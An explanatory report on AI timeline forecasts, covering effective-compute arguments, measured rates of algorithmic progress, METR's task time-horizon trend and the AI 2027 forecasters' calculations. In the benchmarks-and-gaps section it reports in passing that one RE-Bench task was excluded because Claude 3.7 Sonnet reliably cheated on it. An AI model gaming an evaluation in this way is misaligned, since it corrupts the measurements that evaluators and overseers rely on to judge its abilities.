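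Aschenbrenner also explained why he gave so much probability to a few years. He had once thought uncertainty about AGI should spread its possible dates over many decades. He came to think the uncertainty was about how many orders of magnitude of effective compute it would take, and he expected AI developers to get through more than ten in the 2020s. Even in their fastest periods, computer chips had improved by only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade. He expected a much slower pace after the early 2030s, because spending cannot grow much faster than the economy for long and developers will already have specialised their chips for AI. He therefore thought AGI was most likely to arrive before this slowdown, which Cotra and Kokotajlo had also expected in their 2023 discussion.

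### How fast algorithms improve

For language models, Aschenbrenner relied on Epoch AI's research, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) published in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. They modified the Chinchilla scaling law so that each parameter and each token became more valuable over time:

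N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are rates of improvement estimated from the data. In the preferred model, the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is a 2.7-fold improvement per year (interval 1.8 to 6.4), or 0.43 orders of magnitude, slightly less than Aschenbrenner's rate.

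Ho and colleagues extrapolated that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but cautioned that they had not observed a gain of that size anywhere in their data. Some methods help only in large training runs, so a developer could not necessarily use modern methods to make a tiny model match a much larger old one. Developers had also improved their methods and increased their compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill later objected that their model assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and that dropping this assumption might lower the estimated rate of progress by up to a factor of nine. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

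Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They trained small transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the activation function or the way the model represents word order. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the changes, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after they added published estimates for better data and other innovations they had not tested, the total was below 100-fold.

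They found most of the missing gain by comparing training runs of different sizes. The transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level that takes more compute. Extending this pattern to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 training runs, gives a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data adds 3.7-fold, and the remaining innovations add 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and Chinchilla's balance, whose benefits depend on the size of the training run, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

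If this is right, the two numerical terms in Aschenbrenner's count, compute and algorithmic efficiency, are not independent. Part of what looks like steady invention would come from using the transformer, introduced in 2017, in larger and larger training runs. Algorithmic progress would then slow whenever compute growth did.

The measured rate also depends on which older method a researcher uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. Aschenbrenner needed to know how much methods would improve on GPT-4's, and a trend measured against LSTMs may not continue at the same rate from there.

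The evidence for this is only suggestive. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold figure extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change it considerably.

Better data may have mattered more than better model designs. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer designs 3.7-fold. Using both improved it about 15-fold over the six years, or only 1.57-fold a year. They expected small experiments to miss much of the benefit of newer designs, because many of those designs make very large training runs possible. But careful data filtering may help small models more than large ones.

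Other methods give similar or higher estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used benchmark results instead of loss, and its main estimate was sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate based on the falling price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the improvement is about threefold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. By 2026, Ho's best guess had risen to tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. That figure includes post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

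| Source | Yearly gain | Gain over four years (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 0.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 1.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI, including post-training | 10-fold | 4.0 |

Only two of these estimates fall within Aschenbrenner's range of one to three orders of magnitude, although two others are just outside it. The highest is not fully comparable, because he counted gains from post-training separately, as unhobbling. A forecaster who uses the tenfold rate and then adds unhobbling would count some of the same progress twice.

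### Unhobbling has no unit

Aschenbrenner called unhobbling the hardest kind of progress to quantify, and he used several measures as evidence for it. Human raters preferred a small model trained on their feedback to one over 100 times larger without that training. On mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning improved results by more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. On a benchmark of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while Devin, an early coding agent, solved 14% to 23%. In METR's tests of agents, better post-training, tools and scaffolding raised GPT-4's score from 5% to nearly 40%.

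Each result shows a large improvement, but there is no sound way to add them up. A method that cuts the compute needed for mathematics by a factor of ten may not improve writing, and a rise from 5% to 40% has no fixed equivalent in compute. Aschenbrenner thought the gains were roughly as large as those from compute and algorithms. His forecast depends on these gains, because he did not expect a chatbot with more effective compute to do a researcher's job unless developers also turned it into an agent.

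He attempted one conversion. In 2024, a model could usefully reason for a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions of tokens would correspond to months of work, an increase of four orders of magnitude. In experiments with the board game Hex, using about 16 times as much compute during play had the same effect as using ten times as much training compute. If language models followed the same pattern, four orders of magnitude more thinking would match about three orders of magnitude more training compute. He presented this as a rough illustration, and it rests on one game, but the gain would add as much as his highest estimate for physical compute.

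Developers did start training models to reason at length in late 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved early reasoning models' performance on science and mathematics questions as much as using about ten times the pretraining compute would have, but made the models much more expensive to run. Aschenbrenner was right about the direction of progress and one of its main causes, but researchers still had no general way to convert such gains into effective compute.

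### The 2027 projection since 2024

Physical compute has grown about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected. The largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 figures is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 12 to 60 times the compute of GPT-4. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives one writer's estimate of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If a developer used the entire site for three months to train a single model, that model would get about 700 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.8 orders of magnitude more, which is close to the top of Aschenbrenner's range.

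The link between compute growth and new generations of models is no longer so simple. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes GPT-5's smaller final training run to OpenAI's shift towards post-training. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. But a forecaster who looked only at the final training runs would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5.

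Aschenbrenner had also warned that developers could run out of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large deduplicated collection of web pages contained only about 30 trillion. He guessed that developers would find a way around the shortage, but he saw a real chance that progress would stall. It has not stalled so far, though the shortage may still limit larger models. The forum post projects that a model in 2028 will be trained on 2 × 10^28 FLOP with less than a quarter of the ideal amount of data.

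The deadline for Aschenbrenner's main claim is the end of 2027, so it remains open. That date is earlier than most comparable forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that compute-based models centred on the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Even if effective compute reaches Aschenbrenner's figure on time, evaluators will still have to test whether AI can do a researcher's job, by giving AI systems the kind of work that researchers do and recording how much of it they complete.

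## Measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete, March 2025

In March 2025, the evaluation group METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), and many later forecasts used its measurements as their starting point. METR gave AI agents about 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and AI research, and timed human experts on the same tasks. It rated each model by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. Since 2019, the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months.

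### Earlier ideas about task length

Cotra's training horizon also linked AI progress to a length of time, but she had to guess that length. Evaluators can measure a finished model's time horizon without knowing anything about its training.

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the AI Futures Project (the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*), suggests that agents struggle with long tasks because companies train them mostly on short ones. Short tasks are easy to repeat and grade, whereas a model can't practise founding a company many times a day.

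*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), by Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, was a closer forerunner. Ngo proposed calling a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A 1-second AGI would recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A 1-hour AGI would sit exams, diagnose patients and give legal opinions, and a 1-month AGI would found startups and make scientific discoveries. Ngo expected length to matter because staying coherent over time is hard even for people, and because longer tasks are further from anything in a model's training. He thought the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs.

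In the comments on the post, he guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, and called this guess "very haphazard". That rate is a doubling every five and a half months, not far from what METR later measured.

Ngo's standard is much higher than METR's, though. A model has a one-hour time horizon if it completes half of the one-hour tasks in a particular collection. A t-AGI has to outperform experts on most kinds of thinking, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far from being a 1-hour AGI.

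One commenter objected that tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of sensor might each take a person a month, but the commenter expected language models to manage only the summary. Ngo replied that he didn't expect AI to master all one-month tasks at once, only closer together than people would otherwise think. Testing this required comparing human times with AI results on many tasks.

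### The tasks and the timed experts

Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks. They took 97 from HCAST, METR's collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take people about eight hours. The oldest models could do none of these, so METR also wrote 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, each representing a single step of a software developer's work. METR finished writing these before seeing any model's answers to them, so it could not favour tasks that fit the trend.

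| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips |

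For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing quickly. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. People made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, which limits the influence of unusually slow people. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long instead of two and a half. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no successful human attempt. They set every RE-Bench task at eight hours and counted an agent as successful if it matched the average score of people who had worked for about that long.

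Only about half of the human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and METR left out the failures when estimating task length because many had little to do with difficulty. Some people lacked experience with a particular tool, and others gave up early because the bonuses rewarded moving on to an easier task. Leaving out the failures probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, since only the people who found a quick route finished. METR also calculated a time horizon for its contractors in the same way as for the models and got only about 1.5 hours, although they could spend up to eight hours on a task. METR considered this figure artificially low.

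Another objection is that time is a poor measure of difficulty. In *47*, the podcast host Filan (2026) raised this with David Rein, who co-wrote the paper. Filan pointed out that multiplying two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may take equally long for people who know how, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein answered that METR left out expertise on purpose, because other benchmarks already measured it. By 2025, models could solve olympiad mathematics problems that defeat nearly everyone, yet they often failed at slightly complicated errands. He hoped that the time a task takes someone who already has the necessary expertise would come closer to measuring the ability to carry out a long series of actions.

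### From success rates to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ran each model on each task about eight times. Most models worked inside a simple scaffold that let them run programs and see the results. GPT-2 could not use the scaffold, so METR gave it a score of zero on the longer tasks, where the far more capable GPT-3 had also scored zero.

For each model, they then fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

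p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person and h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so p is σ(0), or one half.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%:

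0.8 = 1/(1 + e^−x), so e^−x = 1/4 and x = log 4

β(log h − log t) = log 4

t = h(1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the 80% horizon is 60 × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or about 12 minutes. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so an AI model with these values would succeed on 20% of tasks that take five hours. The 50% horizon was typically five times the 80% horizon for the models METR tested.

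The method comes from exam statistics, where researchers estimate question difficulty and student ability together from the answers. METR instead set each task's difficulty in advance, using the time humans took to complete it, so a model's horizon does not depend on which other models were tested and is measured in minutes rather than abstract points.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often misread it as how long an agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. It might also run all night and fail at a task that a person could do in ten minutes. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people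 could share the work.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length, and a model's chance of success on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, released later in 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

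### The trend from 2019 to 2025

The longer a task took humans, the less often AI models completed it. Averaged across the models, success fell steadily with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 83% of the variation between tasks. GPT-3 could complete some tasks that needed only a few words, but failed every task that took humans longer than a minute. A GPT-4 version from November 2023 had a horizon of about nine minutes, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

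Across all the models, the time horizon doubled every 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days), or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a fixed date.

According to Rein, Ben West drew the first version of the graph in December 2024 using only that year's models, whose horizon was doubling about every four months. A trend based on so few models over so short a period could easily mislead, so the team wrote the very short tasks to extend the measurement back to GPT-2. Without those tasks, the horizon of the 2023 to 2025 models doubled every 191 days, close to the longer trend. With all the tasks included, the horizon of the 2024 models still appeared to double faster, every 104 days, but the team could not tell whether this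 was a real acceleration or noise.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" expresses more confidence in the growth rate than in any single model's time horizon. If the tasks of a certain length are unusually hard, every model's horizon is measured too low, but the slope of the line through the horizons hardly changes.

Kwa and colleagues then extended the line to a horizon of one month, which they defined as 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because of Ngo's examples of what a 1-month AGI could do, and partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. From 59 minutes, reaching a month takes a 170-fold increase:

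log2(170) ≈ 7.4 doublings

7.4 × 212 days ≈ 4.3 years

This gives mid-2029 when counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025. The paper's own range, which allows for statistical uncertainty, was late 2028 to early 2031. The paper called the extrapolation naive because it assumes the growth rate stays the same and that the results carry over to real work.

An error in the growth rate affects the forecast far more than an error in the horizons, as it did in the compute forecasts. If every horizon were half as long as measured, the date would come one doubling, or seven months, later. If the doubling time were twice as long as measured, the wait would grow from 4.3 years to 8.6.

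To see what had improved, METR's researchers and contractors read records of the agents' attempts. Repeating an action that had already failed caused 12 of 31 sampled failures by GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1. Newer models were also better at reasoning and using tools, but they still did badly when they had no clear way to check their work or had to look for information without being prompted. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, although its failures were on harder tasks than GPT-4's.

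Higher spending per attempt does not appear to explain the longer horizons. If it did, agents might never have been cheaper than people on long tasks, but more than 80% of successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what an expert would have earned for the same work. For most models, success also levelled off long before they reached their computing limit, so a larger budget alone would not have helped much.

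### Messier and more realistic work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions, a program scores the result, and the agent doesn't have to deal with colleagues or rivals. A trend on such tasks could overstate progress on real work, so Kwa and colleagues ran three checks.

METR rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation was new, whether a mistake was irreversible and whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered agents' success rate by about 8%. But agents improved just as quickly on messier tasks as on less messy ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points from the start of 2023.

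This suggests that progress on messier tasks comes later but no more slowly, though the tasks tested were only mildly messy. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while METR judged that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Rein mentioned a colleague who would not call any of the tasks messy, because much of the difficulty in real work is deciding what to do.

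The second check used SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real problems from open-source software projects. People had already estimated how long each problem would take to fix. The table lists the models in order of release.

| Model | Time horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Time horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
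| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

Growth was again exponential but faster, with a doubling time of about 70 days. METR thinks the human time estimates caused much of the difference, because they assumed an engineer who already knew the code. When its own contractors tried four problems from the easiest group, estimated at about four minutes each, they took 33 minutes on average. If the easy problems take longer than estimated, the weaker models' time horizons are too short and the trend line is too steep. These results support exponential growth, but not a particular rate.

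Finally, METR gave agents five real problems from its own software. The code's maintainers solved them 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did. The agents' time horizons predicted their results only when METR used the contractors' times to measure the length of the tasks. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and the agents never completed it in about 30 attempts. A one-hour horizon therefore means an hour of work for a capable newcomer, which may be a few minutes for someone who knows the project. The size of this gap is very uncertain because METR tested only five problems.

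### Other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across nine benchmarks, including some far from software engineering. Horizons also grew exponentially in the other fields, but from very different levels. Thomas Kwa wrote in a post for METR (2026) that horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived images poorly.

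At a doubling time of seven months, a 40- to 100-fold difference in time horizon means a delay of roughly three to four years. An agent could therefore do an hour-long programming task years before it could do an hour of clicking through ordinary office software. METR expects the differences across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Forecasters can use the original horizon to estimate when software research will be automated, but for the whole economy they would need a horizon for each kind of work, and many of those have not been measured.

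The time a task takes humans may not predict whether models succeed at it in every domain. Kwa noted that on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no relationship to whether a model could do it. Price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours, and he had no explanation for the result.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR's curve describes how success falls with length, but it does not explain why. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple mechanism. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. The probability of success is then:

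p = (1/2)^(t/h)

This is the law of radioactive decay, and the 50% time horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days. This explains why an agent can complete an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one, even if the longer task only requires more of the same work.

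The two formulas agree at the horizon and differ most on long tasks. For a model with a one-hour horizon, using the earlier β of 0.86, they give:

| Task length | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

Ord judged that his version fitted METR's data about as well overall, with one adjustable number per AI model instead of two, though he compared the curves by eye and called for a proper statistical test. His version implies that a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about a quarter, a difference he considered within the margin of error. On the seven eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 4% of the time. Ord's formula predicts 0.4% and METR's predicts 11%,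 but seven tasks are too few to show which is more accurate. In 2026, METR tried a more flexible version of Ord's curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. This version predicted unseen results about as well as METR's original method.

With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. If horizons double every seven months, agents reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after they reach 50%, so dependable agents would arrive much later than the main trend suggests. Nobody has measured horizons at such high reliability. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

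In Ord's model, halving the failure rate doubles every horizon, which also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same pace. He took the model's fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all go right, and that agents rarely recover from a mistake.

People seem to recover from mistakes more often than AI agents do. In METR's data, human success had fallen to 50% at an hour and a half but was still above 20% at 12 hours, much higher than a constant failure rate would predict. Ord pointed out that this could instead come from averaging people of different ability, because the weaker ones fail early and those who remain on the longest tasks are the least likely to fail.

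A similar effect probably applies to AI agents, because some tasks are harder per minute than others. GPT-5's results support this. It got the same result on every attempt for about two-thirds of the tasks close to its horizon. If it had the same failure rate on every task, it would have had both successes and failures on nearly every task in that range. Its failures depended heavily on the task, so a single half-life is at best an average over very different tasks.

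### Why forecasters adopted the measure

Before 2025, following AI progress over many years meant moving from one benchmark to the next. A typical benchmark starts out too hard for every model and saturates a few years later, and nobody could say how much harder its replacement was. Rein told Filan that METR aimed to plot progress on a single vertical axis. The time horizon put GPT-2, which can do tasks of a few seconds, on the same scale as models that can do hour-long tasks.

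The unit is also easier for people outside the field to understand, because they can picture an hour of a programmer's work, even if METR's definition of the hour takes some explaining. An employer cannot tell from loss or FLOP what a model can do, and Aschenbrenner's comparison with schoolchildren was not based on measurement.

METR's trend appealed to timeline forecasters mainly because they could use it without a compute requirement, whether derived from biology or from prediction loss. They could extend a line through existing results and check it against each new model within months.

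Forecasters still have to judge how long a horizon is long enough, as METR did when it chose one month. At the measured rate, a tenfold error in that threshold moves the date by about two years, much as an extra order of magnitude in Cotra's compute requirement does. But a month of work is easier to argue about than 10^34 FLOP, because people can look at what employees do in a month. A speaker in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called the trend "very load bearing" in many people's thinking about timelines.

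Rein had doubted that there would be a steady trend, because progress seemed to depend on the decisions of a few companies. After seeing the results, he came to think of the trend as something like an economic model, in which competing firms keep putting more money and computing power into their systems. Between GPT-2 and early 2025, the training compute of leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold. Anyone who extends the trend without mentioning compute is still assuming that this growth, or something that can replace it, will continue.

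## Turning the task-length trend into forecast dates, 2025

To get a date from METR's trend, a forecaster has to choose the task length that counts as the milestone, the doubling time, and whether that time stays constant (exponential growth) or shrinks with each doubling (superexponential growth). In 2025, forecasters using the same graph made these choices differently and arrived at dates several years apart.

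### From one hour to one month

METR extrapolated from a one-hour horizon in February 2025 to a work month of 167 hours, which requires 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the horizon reaches a work month in mid-2029. At four months per doubling, roughly the pace since 2024, it does so in August 2027, 22 months earlier.

For superexponential growth, the forecaster also has to decide how much shorter each doubling is than the last. Suppose the answer is 10%. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take:

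T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, 7.4 doublings take 38 months, which puts the milestone in April 2028. Under this assumption, any number of doublings would fit within 70 months, so the horizon would become infinite at that point.

| Milestone | Exponential, 7 months | Exponential, 4 months | Superexponential, first doubling 7 months | Superexponential, first doubling 4 months |
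|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | Mid-2029 | August 2027 | April 2028 | Late 2026 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2031 | Late 2028 | Early 2029 | Mid-2027 |
| Ten work years | Mid-2033 | Late 2029 | Late 2029 | Late 2027 |
| Infinite horizon | Never | Never | Late 2030 | Mid-2028 |

With seven-month doublings, moving the milestone from one-month tasks to ten-year tasks delays the forecast date by four years if growth is exponential, but by only about a year and a half if it is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. A forecaster who is confident of superexponential growth can therefore be less precise about the milestone. But the date then depends on the 10% figure, which is very hard to estimate from a dozen models.

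The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was only 15 minutes, so a forecaster who wants agents to succeed at four out of five month-long tasks has to add two doublings, or eight to 14 months.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario, published in April 2025, in which an AI company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave two calculations to show that this date was plausible. Eli Lifland was the AI Futures Project's in-house forecaster, and Nikola Jurkovic worked at METR.

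To reach their milestone, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must do the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, but it doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

The simpler calculation, which they call time-horizon extension, starts from the 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals.

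| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon needed on METR's tasks | 10 work years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 work months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Chance of exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Chance of superexponential growth | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that doublings slow down | 10% | 10% |
| Time to make the agents fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
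| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to complete real projects that take the best engineers about six months. He raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks come with better feedback than real work, and because the people METR timed were less skilled than a leading company's best engineers and new to the code. His upper figure of 1,200 years is longer than any coding project and reflects doubt about how well the tasks represent real work.

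A computer simulation then drew a random value for each input, calculated the date, and repeated this thousands of times. With Lifland's central values, the horizon has to double about 16 times. Without AI helping with the research, a superhuman coder would then arrive in mid-2031 if growth were exponential and in mid-2028 if it were superexponential. With Jurkovic's central values, the horizon has to double only ten times, and the corresponding dates are early 2029 and late 2027.

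Yet both forecasters' medians fell in 2027. The simulation also assumed that AI systems would increasingly speed up AI research, so even the "exponential" runs sped up over time. By the time a superhuman coder existed, algorithms would be improving 8.5 times as fast in Lifland's version and 5.5 times as fast in Jurkovic's. METR's faster trend also reaches the one-month milestone in 2027, but the AI Futures Project called this agreement something of a coincidence. The project's own milestone was harder to reach, which it offset by giving more weight to superexponential growth.

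### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second calculation, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with the date when AI agents saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. He and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems, leaving out one because agents could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They set saturation at a score of 1.5, about what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. The best agent had reached roughly 0.6.

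The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming that scores would level off at about 2.0. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026, and each forecaster then adjusted this date by judgment. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ended in November 2026.

An agent that saturates RE-Bench would still be unable to do much of an engineer's work. The forecasters listed the abilities it would lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each would take. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied separate estimates.

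| Remaining gap | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
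| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The median dates, which allowed for research speeding up along the way, were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three moved their overall forecasts later, to 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively, to account for influences outside the model. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters explained that governments might intervene, companies might have setbacks, and developers might not make superhuman coders their main priority.

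Only the estimates for task length and cost were based on much data. For work without clear feedback, Lifland guessed that removing automatic scoring from RE-Bench would set agents back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real projects have even less feedback, and then by 10% to 50%, because agents would already have learned some of the skill. The resulting range was 0.8 to 45 months.

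A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that such forecasts have a poor record because people keep finding new gaps after AI closes the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were much further from the final goal, with the concession that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. The row for overlooked gaps is meant to account for this problem, and the forecasters' estimates for it differ almost fivefold.

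The group's most likely single year was 2027, but most of its medians were later. Many readers mistook 2027 for its central estimate. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old most likely year with a newer median, which made the group's later revision look larger than it was.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and led the project, said that the group had formed its views and written most of *AI 2027* before METR published its graph, so the graph was not what led them to expect AGI so soon. The calculations were closer to a test of whether those views fitted the new evidence. Still, Lifland later said that the modelling was a large part of why Kokotajlo had moved his median back to 2028.

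### The case for superexponential growth

METR's paper contains the main argument for superexponential growth. If an AI system could complete at least 80% of the tasks that human experts can do at every task length, its 80% horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

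Another argument is that later doublings in task length should be easier because they require fewer new skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more knowledge. To complete a project that takes years, an agent has to plan, divide the work into parts, notice mistakes and change course. An agent that can do this for a one-year project may need to learn little more for a two-year project.

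The infinite horizon is uncertain. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in a footnote that METR measures the share of tasks an agent completes, not whether it does better than people. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite. Even METR's human contractors had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours.

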